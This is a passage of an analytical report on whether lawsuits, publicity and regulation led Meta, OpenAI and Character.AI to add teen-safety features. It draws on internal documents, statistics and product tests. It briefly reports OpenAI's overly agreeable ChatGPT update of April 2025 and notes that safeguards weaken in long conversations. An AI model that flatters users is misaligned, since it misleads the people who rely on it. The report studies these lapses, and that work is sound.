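Meta's decision to extend the default to existing users in 2024 is harder to explain. The school districts say that discovery ended before they could properly investigate Teen Accounts. In early 2026, five senators asked Mark Zuckerberg why the company had waited and which teams were involved, according to Senator Brian Schatz's *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*.

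### Private messages and suspicious adults

In August 2018 Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work against harmful content, emailed Adam Mosseri, who became head of Instagram later that year. Rosen described strangers finding girls on Instagram and Facebook and sending them private messages. "That is where all the bad stuff happens", he wrote, and he mentioned unwanted explicit images as one of the less serious results.

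In April 2024, 68 months after Rosen's email, Instagram said it would soon test a tool that blurs nude images in private messages and is on by default for under-18s, according to Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024). A year later, Instagram stopped under-16s from turning the protection off without a parent's permission, according to an update in Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024).

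The 68 months overstate how long Meta did nothing about the problem. Rosen's email described a danger but didn't propose blurring images, and in March 2021 Instagram began blocking adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them. In a deposition reported by Courtney Rozen of Reuters, Mosseri defended the company's caution about private messages, saying, "A lot of people don't want us reading their messages." The 2024 tool avoids this privacy problem by checking images on the user's device. If Meta needed years to make that work well, development time is a better explanation for part of this delay than for the delay over private accounts.

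Meta also knew that Instagram was helping suspicious adults find children. In June 2019 its executives received a report about the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", Meta's term for accounts that behaved in a predatory way towards children. Minors made up 27% of those recommendations, compared with 7% of recommendations to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram had recommended 2 million minors' accounts to groomers. The Federal Trade Commission presented the report in an antitrust trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025).

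Meta said it had begun work on restricting these recommendations in 2018, before the report. In July 2021 it introduced technology to stop suspicious adults from finding teenagers' accounts, starting in five countries. Meta's claim and the criticism of its delay could both be true, because understaffing slows a project. According to a planning document for the first half of 2019, Instagram's safety team was too small to do "major proactive work" on sexual solicitation and some forms of child exploitation. In February 2019 Rosen wrote that, after talking to Zuckerberg, he had concluded that Instagram's limited resources were "deliberate".

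Rosen testified that it would be unfair to say Meta had starved the team, and that nobody else in the industry had invested as much in these problems. Still, a company that uses slow development as an excuse has to explain how many people it assigned to the work.

The school districts' lawyers seem to be wrong in dating the figure of nearly 2 million minors to 2023, two years after Meta's new technology. The business news site PYMNTS says the 2019 report contained the same figure and the same estimate that 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request. The problem did continue after the first fix, though. According to the brief, an internal audit in 2022 found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially dangerous adults to teenagers in a single day.

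The table measures each lag from the earliest known internal document.

| What Meta knew | Earliest known date | First protection | Lag | Later protection | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers were sending harmful private messages | August 2018 | March 2021: limits on adults messaging teenagers | 31 months | April 2024: image blurring announced | 68 months |
| Instagram was recommending minors to suspicious adults | June 2019 | July 2021: teenagers hidden from those adults | 25 months | None identified | None |
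| Users wanted teenagers' accounts to be private | Autumn 2019 | July 2021: private accounts for new under-16s | 20 to 22 months | September 2024: Teen Accounts | Almost 5 years |

### Protections that Meta tested and rejected

Internal research also helps explain why Instagram made hiding like counts optional in 2021. According to the brief, Meta's researchers found that hiding the counts made people less likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others. But hiding them also reduced advertising revenue by about 1% and time spent by 0.29%, and one document called the change "pretty negative" for Facebook's metrics.

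Only 0.72% of users chose to hide the counts after the launch. Meta had voluntarily studied the problem and learned what would help, as the companies say they do, but it chose a weaker protection partly because of the cost.

In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery while it consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom recommended a ban. It lifted the ban in May 2020, although Zuckerberg told staff not to promote the filters. Meta had worried that people would go elsewhere if it restricted the filters. One executive, the parent of two teenage girls, told Zuckerberg in an email that lifting the ban wasn't "the right call given the risks".

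### Meta's answer

In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of citing its documents selectively and says it has worked to protect teenagers for more than a decade. It lists suicide prevention tools (2017), help for people searching for self-harm content (2020), and the message limits and private accounts (2021). A Meta spokesperson also told Scripps News that the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to the television station KOAA.

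Meta has a point about selection. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a campaign group's summary of the brief, says that Meta only began introducing private defaults in 2024, but the brief itself describes the partial version of 2021. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), a witness quoted a Meta employee as writing that "child safety is an explicit non-goal this half". The quotation alone doesn't show whether Meta had stopped caring about children's safety for six months or one team was leaving the work to another.

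The school districts' lawyers also stretch one of their numbers. They multiply the 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day by 365 and describe the result as 1.9 billion interactions between adults and minors. But when they introduce the daily figure, they don't say that every interaction involved an adult.

None of this explains the delay over private accounts. Meta could have done years of useful safety work and still rejected this proposal because it might hurt the business. Meta now cites private accounts as a decision that "could hurt engagement and growth" to show that it puts teenagers first. Both sides therefore agree that the change carried this risk. Meta emphasises that it eventually made the change anyway, while the school districts focus on how long it refused.

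### Flags and warnings at chatbot companies

The public has seen far fewer internal documents from chatbot companies, because the main cases have settled or are still in early stages. So most claims about what these companies knew are still untested allegations.

The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. The number allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, about nine months after the first of those flags.

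An automated flag doesn't mean any employee knew about Adam. A single flag is weak evidence of danger, because false alarms are common. Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, even though a detector may misread the same person repeatedly. If the allegation is right, OpenAI already had the information it needed to notice the pattern but had no process that led somebody to act on it.

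OpenAI trained its models against giving self-harm instructions, which suggests that it knew by early 2023 that suicidal people would use a chatbot. It hasn't said when it discovered a separate problem, that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. That date would help show whether the delay came from ignorance.

The clearest example of a warning before a model launch is in OpenAI's own account of the overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its formal tests and trials with users looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI could easily fix the problem by going back to the previous version. With Instagram's proposal for private accounts, the warning was more specific and the fix was harder.

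Claims about GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 are more serious but less certain. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the week of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was mainly worried about more powerful systems, so his criticism doesn't show that anyone had warned OpenAI about risks to vulnerable ChatGPT users.

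Megan Garcia alleges in her complaint that Character.AI's founders had worked on a similar chatbot at Google, which declined to release it because of safety concerns. If so, the founders knew of objections to this kind of product before they started the company. The complaint doesn't establish that Google foresaw the particular danger to teenagers, and because the case settled, a trial probably won't either.

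Meta's guidelines permitting romantic chatbot conversations with children differ from an ignored warning because they show what the company had approved. Shelby Knox of the campaign group ParentsTogether Action said that rules like these were "not an oversight", according to Common Dreams. Ignorance can't explain why Meta's chatbots lacked protection against these conversations, because the company's own written rules allowed them.

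### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated system had detected the account, and staff had reviewed it and considered telling the police but decided not to, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

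The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson represents plaintiffs, but OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. On 26 February, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rule then required.

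O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made the rule more flexible because a user planning violence might not tell ChatGPT the target, method and time. Under the new rule, the company would report the account to the police.

The shooting may not fully explain the change. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. She didn't say when the looser rule took effect. If it took effect before 10 February, OpenAI apparently didn't use it to reassess accounts it had already banned.

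Other changes more clearly followed the shooting. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, which the government had requested, and said it would get better at catching banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

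In this case OpenAI knew about a worrying user, which is different from knowing about a defect in its product. Whether it should have called the police in June depends partly on how many similar accounts it had banned. If it had banned 1,000 and one of those users went on to attack people, reporting them all might have prevented the attack, but it would also have given the police the private conversations of 999 people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to judge either the old rule or the new one.

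### Hindsight and a fair sample of warnings

The Tumbler Ridge account stands out because of what its owner did later. Internal warnings likewise stand out when later events prove them right. Suppose employees at Fernway, the invented chatbot company, write 100 warnings over several years, and ten turn out to describe real dangers.

| | Fernway acts | Fernway doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 6 | 4 |
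| False alarm | 30 | 60 |

Fernway acts on six of the ten real dangers it is warned about and a third of the false alarms. The six dangers it fixes injure nobody, so nobody sues over them. Lawyers later find the four warnings it ignored, and jurors see a company that ignored every warning they are shown. Those four warnings could still prove that Fernway was negligent in those cases, but they can't show how it usually responds to a warning, let alone how companies that nobody has sued respond.

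Discovery can also miss warnings, because lawyers can't find data that no longer exist. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn stood by the claim that Meta had erased data on grooming and sexual harm in virtual reality. Meta cited privacy laws covering children under 13. Missing records may make companies look better than they are, even though the selection of documents may make them look worse.

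Regular surveys avoid some of this problem. In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked users about bad experiences so that it could "track our progress each half", according to an internal report by Instagram (2024) that later became a court exhibit. According to the school districts' brief, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Instagram chose the questions before it knew the answers or which lawsuits would follow. But surveys that measure how common a harm is don't show what employees proposed to do about it.

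A fair sample would start with warnings rather than injuries. Researchers would collect every written safety warning from a fixed period, such as 2019 to 2021, or a random selection if there were too many to rate. They would include several companies, some of which nobody had sued, and search launch reviews and safety teams' task lists as well as email. Raters who didn't know what happened later would then judge how serious and specific each warning was, how good its evidence was, and how much work the proposed fix needed. The researchers would also record the estimated number of users the company would lose by making the fix, what the company decided, and when.

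Companies are unlikely to volunteer such records, so a regulator would probably have to demand them. Comparing equally serious warnings would then show whether companies took longest to act when the fix would reduce use, when it needed the most engineering, or when no legal deadline was near.

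## Does the sequence show cause?

Meta announces safety changes so often that some will follow lawsuits by coincidence. Wood's first study lists 61 changes by Meta over about seven and a quarter years, an average of 8.4 a year. If Meta had made them at random times, the chance of at least one in the two weeks after a given lawsuit would have been about 28%. A feature's release soon after a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence by itself that the lawsuit caused it. Stronger evidence would show that the company acted sooner, or did more, than it would have without the suit.

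### The chance of a coincidence

Suppose a company makes r changes a year at random times. The chance that at least one comes within d days after an event is

1 − exp(−rd/365)

Here rd/365 is the average number of changes in a period of d days, and exp(−rd/365) is the chance that there are none. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) derives nearly the same result another way. If a company makes N changes over T days, each has a d/T chance of landing in the d days after the event, so the chance that all of them miss that period is (1 − d/T)^N. For Meta, N is 61, T is about 2,646 and d is 14, which again gives a 28% chance that at least one change lands in the period.

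| Changes a year | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 7% | 14% | 28% | 63% |
| 8.4 (Meta's average) | 15% | 28% | 50% | 87% |

A two-week lag is thus much stronger evidence of cause for a company that rarely changes its product than for Meta. The length of time that counts as "soon after" a lawsuit matters just as much. Someone who chooses three months after looking at the dates can make almost any large company seem to be responding to lawsuits.

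Coincidence is a poor explanation for some of the shortest lags. Character.AI announced its crisis pop-up one day after Megan Garcia sued. Even a company that made changes as often as Meta would have only about a 2% chance of making one that soon by coincidence. But the suit may have hastened only the announcement.

The calculation also depends on which changes count. Many of Meta's 61 changes were unrelated to the harm in any particular lawsuit. If only a quarter were relevant, the chance of a match within two weeks would fall from 28% to about 8%. But people who already know the dates may define "relevant" too loosely.

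Several matches are more informative than one. If a company like Meta faced ten lawsuits at widely spaced times, about three would have a change within two weeks by chance. Six or more would match by chance only about 3% of the time. For a company that makes one change a year, three or more of the ten would match by chance about 0.5% of the time.

### When lawsuits and features cluster

These figures assume that changes come at random times, but companies make many in some years and few in others. If a company makes 20 changes in one year and four in each of the next three, it averages eight a year, which implies a 26% chance of a match within two weeks. But the chance is 54% for a lawsuit in the busy year and 14% for one in a quiet year. If most of the lawsuits also come in the busy year, using the average makes coincidence look much less likely than it is.

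Announcing several changes together has the opposite effect, because Wood counted each one separately. If Meta announced its 61 changes on only 30 days, the chance of a match within two weeks would fall to about 15%.

Donges and colleagues faced the clustering problem when they tested whether floods lead to epidemics. They used 3,468 floods and 1,152 outbreaks from 1950 to 2009, matched by country. About 20% of outbreaks came within a month after a flood, and more than 50% came within 12 months, both more than random timing would produce. But in tropical countries both floods and epidemics tend to come in the rainy season, so the 12-month result may partly reflect unrelated events in successive seasons.

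Since the autumn of 2025, public concern about teenagers using chatbots may have led families to sue, senators to hold hearings and companies to release safety features, all in the same months. In that case, the features would closely follow the lawsuits even if no company had released them in response to a lawsuit.

Donges and colleagues suggest comparing real dates with simulated ones that cluster in the same way, which can be made, for example, by shuffling the gaps between events. The method needs many events, and most chatbot companies have too few.

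The flood study also shows that the result depends on which event the count starts from. Although 20% of outbreaks followed a flood within a month, only about 7% of floods preceded an outbreak. Histories of safety features usually start with a feature and work backward to a lawsuit or death, which is like starting with the outbreaks. To learn how often lawsuits lead to features, one has to start with all the lawsuits, including those after which nothing changed.

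### Several triggers, and responses that come first

Five events could each have prompted a chatbot company to act between 26 August and 5 November 2025: the Raine lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, the Senate hearing, the Senate bill on companion chatbots and the start of New York's law. Of the 72 days in that period, 44 were within two weeks after at least one of these events, so a feature released on a random day would have had a 61% chance of looking like a response to one of them. Adding the letters from attorneys general and the news investigations would raise that chance.

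These events are too close together for dates alone to show which of them prompted a feature, but the feature's content sometimes can, as with OpenAI's alerts to parents. A general improvement in how ChatGPT handles distress, however, could be a response to any of the five.

Companies may also respond before an event becomes public, as Meta did when it deleted its rules on romantic chats before Reuters published them. Researchers who counted only changes made after publication would treat this deletion as unprompted.

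Announcing a feature can also give a state something to sue over, so a study needs to test whether lawsuits tend to follow features as well as the reverse.

### How often an incident changes a product

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) started with incidents instead of features. It examined 1,060 entries in AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. The table gives the most relevant responses to these incidents, and one incident can have several.

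| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.04% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.68% |
| Lawsuit or other legal complaint | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.42% |
| Design or development change | 112 | 10.57% |
| New law or internal policy | 79 | 7.45% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.43% |

About half of the incidents led to a public statement, but only about one in ten led to a known change in the system's design or development. For 28% of the incidents, at least one of the last four responses in the table followed. The well-known cases in which a company changed its product soon after a scandal are therefore not typical of AI incidents.

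The true share of design changes may be higher, because companies don't disclose all their internal fixes. The researchers also used entries submitted before December 2024, so companies had little time to respond to recent incidents. The collection includes Garcia's lawsuit, for example, but Character.AI's model for teenagers and its ban on open-ended chats for minors probably came too late to be counted.

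The classification also contains some error. A language model sorted the responses, and 87% of its decisions about which ones had occurred matched those of human coders. The 13% error rate is larger than the 10.57% share of design changes, so that exact figure deserves little trust. The incidents also range from an offensive photo filter to car crashes, and companies may well respond more often to deaths.

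*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 9,705 entries from AIAAIC and two other collections. It classified the reported responses in 6,893 entries. Its language model found no response to an AI incident in another 2,803, and formatting errors excluded the other nine. Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. Legal or regulatory actions appeared in 33.5% to 44.6%, and denials or other defensive responses in 3.3% to 4.4%.

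Restrictions appear in roughly 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries, a lower rate than among only the entries with a reported response. Some of these restrictions, such as blocking a service in one country, are not safety features in the ordinary sense.

Popchanovska and colleagues caution that their classification "does not verify that an action was carried out". It combines promises with completed changes, and it relies on news reports, which cover lawsuits and fines more often than engineering work. The study also used only one article per entry, usually the first one linked to the incident, so it would rarely capture a feature that took five months to build.

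Some responses in the data had little to do with the incident. In one entry, researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers received dangerous advice from ChatGPT. The classification includes OpenAI's break reminders as a restriction, although the article described them as a response to wider criticism, not to the study. In another entry, ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having killed two of his sons. That entry also has a restriction label, but only because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different AI tool. Counting responses this way can repeat the mistake of treating anything reported after an incident as a result of it.

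### Harms that never happened

Collections of incidents also leave out the harms that early protections prevented. Suppose chatbot companies face 100 dangers and add protections against 60 of them before anyone gets hurt. Protected dangers lead to a publicized harm one time in 20, and unprotected ones half the time. There are then three harms from the 60 protected dangers and 20 from the other 40. The companies add the missing protection after each of those 20 harms.

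A researcher who studies the 23 publicized harms will find that in 20 of them (87%), companies added a protection only after the harm. But of the 80 protections the companies built, 60 (75%) came before any harm. The protections that worked best are the hardest to find in the record because the injuries they prevented left nothing to report.

This means that researchers can't answer the question from a collection of incidents. It doesn't mean that most real protections are anticipatory, since the 60 is invented. Lists of features are better than collections of incidents because they include protections, such as OpenAI's early training against self-harm instructions, whether or not a scandal came first. But they omit changes that companies never announced, and they can't show how many people would otherwise have been hurt.

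### Safer scanners after radiation accidents

Medical equipment provides better evidence of cause. In October 2009 US regulators warned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The hospital had set up a scanner wrongly. Over the next two years The New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation. In a 2010 survey, 25% of patients said radiation from CT scans could raise the risk of cancer, compared with 3% in a 2002 survey.

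Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, tested whether the accidents and publicity led to safer machines. They compared eight categories of patents concerned with radiation safety, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 other categories covering the same kind of equipment. The patents dated from 2005 to 2015.

The method, difference-in-differences, measures how much safety patenting changed after the accidents and subtracts the change in the comparison group. This removes the effect of anything that affected all radiation equipment equally, such as a general rise in research spending. From 2010, each safety category averaged 1.78 more patent applications a year than it would have if it had followed the same trend as the other categories. The expected average was about 1.63 a year, so the increase was about 110%.

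That figure may be too high, because manufacturers could have moved engineers from other scanner work to safety, which would have lowered patenting in the comparison group. Galasso and Luo therefore tried comparison groups that the accidents were less likely to affect, such as other diagnostic devices and medical implants, and estimated an increase of 56% to 87%. In their strictest test, they left out every firm that patented in both groups, which removed more than half of the safety patents. The increase was still 36%, though the evidence for it was weaker.

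Before the accidents, patenting in the safety categories wasn't growing significantly faster than in the others, which makes it more likely that the accidents caused the later difference. That difference grew gradually and became statistically significant only in 2013, so it would not have been visible in new patents in the weeks after the accidents.

Manufacturers made the easier changes sooner, such as adding dose displays and warnings when a setting was too high. A harder change was reviving a method of constructing images that the industry had shelved decades earlier because it was too slow. The method could cut the dose by up to 90%, but the images looked unfamiliar and radiologists had to retrain. Chatbot companies have likewise been quicker to add crisis pop-ups than age prediction.

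Galasso and Luo attribute the new patents mainly to demand. Hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners, while the number of high-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to other procedures. But the Food and Drug Administration also investigated and recommended improvements, some of which the industry wrote into its standards, and Congress held a hearing. The study is good evidence that publicized harm, together with the official reaction to it, can cause companies to develop safety features. It can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the regulators' actions, and it doesn't test the effect of lawsuits.

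Demand may also be weaker for chatbots, because parents can't compare their safety as easily as a hospital can compare scanners' doses.

Firms whose scanners were not involved in the accidents, including Siemens and Philips, also responded. This makes it harder to study chatbots by comparing companies that families have sued with companies they haven't. If Anthropic improved its safeguards partly because of the suits against OpenAI, the comparison would understate the influence of those suits.

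### Recalls, liability and bad press

Findings on recalls are less consistent. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) studied medical device firms. According to Galasso and Luo's summary, recalls reduced innovation at the recalling firm and increased it at rivals. They add that a study of drugs withdrawn from the market found the reverse. Both studies looked at new products in general, so neither shows whether the firms made their products safer.

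Greater legal risk doesn't always encourage development either. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when legal risk rose for the US suppliers of polymers used in them. The suppliers responded by restricting sales to implant makers. But in another study, they found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. The effect seems to depend on whether a company can reduce its risk more cheaply by improving a product or by leaving the market.

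The closest large study to the chatbot question covers Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, Marchal, Hoes and colleagues (2025) compared 19,560 news articles with 252 changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community rules. They added up the negative coverage since a platform's last change and estimated how it affected the chance of another. Each additional unit of negative coverage was associated with a 6% higher chance of a policy change, with the strongest effect in the first three months. They found no significant effect in the other direction, from policy changes to negative coverage.

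This supports the view that publicity matters, and it relies on many more events than the history of chatbots provides. However, the study ignored the content of the changes, so a new rule against self-harm images counted the same as a new clause about advertising data. Marchal and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause.

They found that more coverage of regulatory action was associated with a lower chance of a policy change. This is weak evidence against the legal explanation, because the number of articles about regulators is a poor measure of legal pressure from a deadline like the Design Code's.

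### A study that could test the chatbot cases

A convincing study of chatbots would begin with a list of companies rather than scandals. Researchers could include every chatbot that has had at least a million monthly users since 2023, whether or not anyone had sued the company. They would keep companies that later failed, since leaving them out would bias the sample towards those that survived their lawsuits.

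One team would list the safety features using release notes and archived help pages. It would also repeat the same test conversations every month to catch unannounced changes in a model's behaviour. For each feature, the team would record its general release date, the danger it addresses and whether it is on by default.

Reviewers would classify the features from descriptions without dates or company names, and without seeing the list of lawsuits. Otherwise, someone who knew that a family had just sued over self-harm might classify a vague "well-being update" as a suicide protection. A separate team would list the deaths, news reports, lawsuits, court rulings and legal deadlines. The researchers would decide in advance how many days after an event a feature could appear and still count as a response, and they would combine the two lists only at the end.

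They could then make the same kind of comparison as Galasso and Luo. The invented figures below give the average number of new features per company in the year before and the year after a group of lawsuits about self-harm.

| | Self-harm protections | Unrelated features, such as copyright filters |
|---|---|---|
| Sued companies | 2 before, 7 after | 3 before, 5 after |
| Other companies | 2 before, 5 after | 3 before, 4 after |

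The sued companies added five more self-harm protections than in the previous year. The other companies added three more than in the previous year, so at most two of the sued companies' five are due to the lawsuits. But the sued companies also increased their unrelated features by one more than the others did, perhaps because they were growing faster. Subtracting that difference leaves one extra protection that may be due to the lawsuits, compared with five if we looked only at the sued companies.

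The estimate could still be too low if companies learned from suits against their rivals. Among companies that were not sued, the researchers could check whether makers of companion chatbots responded more than makers of coding assistants, who have less reason to fear the same claim. The estimate could also be too high, because lawyers tend to sue companies with many users and serious problems, and those companies may have been planning more protections anyway. The researchers would therefore compare companies of similar size with similar numbers of teenage users and earlier incidents.

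Court rulings may provide a better test of cause than the lawsuits themselves. Many US courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are more willing than others to let a claim proceed. If two similar companies faced similar suits and publicity, but only one faced a trial because of the judge it was assigned, comparing when they added safety features could separate the effect of legal risk from the effect of the original harm.

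The same data could show whether companies that haven't been sued also add protections before legal deadlines. If development sets the timing, the rate of new protections shouldn't rise after lawsuits or before deadlines once researchers account for industry growth.

The main obstacle to showing cause is the small number of large chatbot companies. Suppose there were six, and families had sued two of them. There are 15 ways to choose two companies from six, so if lawsuits had no effect, there would still be a one in 15 chance that the two sued companies added the most protections. With three sued companies out of ten, the chance would be one in 120. Researchers could enlarge the sample by adding games and social media apps, but an average across such different products would be less useful for explaining what Character.AI or OpenAI did.

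## When an announced feature becomes a working protection

OpenAI announced alerts to parents about eating disorders with ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The alerts went live on 10 September, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates products for families. Counting to that date instead of the announcement lengthens their lag after the Raine lawsuit from 357 to 380 days. Some other features took more than four weeks to appear, and OpenAI didn't tell parents when each one became available.

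Even a release date shows only that a feature exists. Outsiders usually have to pose as teenagers to test whether it works, and they often do so long after the company has taken credit for it.

### Tests of social media features

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, tested Instagram's protections for teenagers in March 2025. In June and July he worked on a fuller test with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They set up accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and malicious strangers, and left the teenagers' accounts on their default settings. They tested the accounts when they were new and again after two weeks.

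Researchers tested 47 of the 53 safety features listed on Meta's website. Only eight worked as advertised, according to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), which campaign groups published with the researchers. Another nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and the remaining 30 (64% of those tested) were ineffective or no longer available.

The 64% includes discontinued tools, such as the "Take a Break" reminder, which Meta still listed in 2025, so it isn't the failure rate of Instagram's current tools. A history of safety features therefore needs to record when each protection ended as well as when it began.

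Meta called the findings "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Meta said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It also disputed a test in which the word filter failed to stop one teenager's account from sending grossly offensive messages to another, saying it had only ever intended the filter to cover message requests. The filter may therefore have worked as designed and still left teenagers exposed to abuse in other messages.

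Researchers at the same two universities later tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Only 35 passed, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. The Star covered the results at the end of June 2026 in *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds*.

The test was strict because a feature had to work and be easy for a young user to find. Eight of the 51 features that failed did so only because they were hard to find. But the researchers couldn't trigger nine, and the other 34 either failed at their purpose or were trivially easy to get round. Misspelling a blocked word, for example, could defeat many filters. TikTok replied that its own review showed its features working as intended. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts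 felt more confident about their child's safety, but this doesn't show that the children were safer.

Safe defaults did well. One of the successes was Instagram's private accounts for teenagers, the protection that Meta's growth team had resisted in 2020.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. In October 2026, the group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s after finding problems with alerts to parents, crisis referrals, friend-like conversation, homework help and age prediction.

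To test the alerts, the group linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts. Testers posed as four invented teenagers who spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts work. That may explain some of the failures, but not all, because some of the accounts had already been linked for longer.

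Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another came three days after. After the launch, alerts came within an hour of testing on the topic. Alerts seem to have become faster, but there were only four of them. The group suspects that the system responds more to a history of worrying conversations than to the severity of any single one. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could mention suicide for the first time without a parent being alerted.

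Three psychiatrists also decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. ChatGPT gave a resource in 77% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 74% after it. The difference is only about six replies, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime. More seriously, about a quarter of the replies lacked a resource in both rounds. However, the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

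OpenAI said its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be right, since real conversations differ from test prompts. OpenAI hasn't published safety data for individual features, so outsiders can't check.

Part of the dispute is about what a feature is for. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. Common Sense Media counts this as a failure. OpenAI told Fried that it made Study Hours flexible on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts.

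The table shows how much the choice of end date affects the lag after the Raine lawsuit.

| ChatGPT protection | Announced | Released | Test result in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about suicide and self-harm | 7 days after the suit | 34 days after | None on new accounts, one on a heavily used account |
| Age prediction | 21 days after | 147 days after | No adult-registered account moved to the teenage version in seven days |
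| Alerts about eating disorders | 357 days after | 380 days after | None on new accounts, one on a heavily used account |

Within a week of the suit, OpenAI promised to send alerts to parents, but more than a year later a teenager's first conversation about suicide could still fail to trigger one.

### Unused controls and bypassed age checks

On both Discord and Snapchat, fewer than 1% of minors have a parent who uses the supervision tools, according to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026). At the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision switched on. More parents use the controls built into devices. In a 2025 survey, 47% of parents said they used screen-time controls on smartphones.

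Low uptake limits how much a better detector can achieve. Suppose 10% of teenagers have linked a parent's account and the alerts catch half of the crises among them. Parents then hear about 5% of all teenagers' crises. A perfect detector would raise that to only 10%, while linking every family would raise it to 50% with the same detector. The benefit may be smaller still, because parents who set up controls are often already involved in their child's online life.

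It also isn't clear that parental controls help the families who use them. The California State Assembly cites a research review that found only one study comparing children's online experiences before and after their parents started using controls. That study reported no effect.

Many children get past age limits by giving a false age. In a survey of 11- to 15-year-olds, 64% of those under 13 used social media, although the most popular platforms set a minimum age of 13.

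Age prediction should catch some of these children. To test it, Common Sense Media registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics like middle school and puberty, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A parent who saw those replies might wrongly assume that the protections were on.

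OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. Meanwhile, users get some extra protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. A seven-day test therefore shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week without the full protections, but the system might still have acted later.

Stricter age checks can lead people to avoid them. Sign-ups for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 1,400% within hours after new duties under the UK's Online Safety Act took effect. Many of the new users were probably adults who didn't want to prove their age, so the figure doesn't show how many children got round the checks.

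### Why a filter can miss a long conversation

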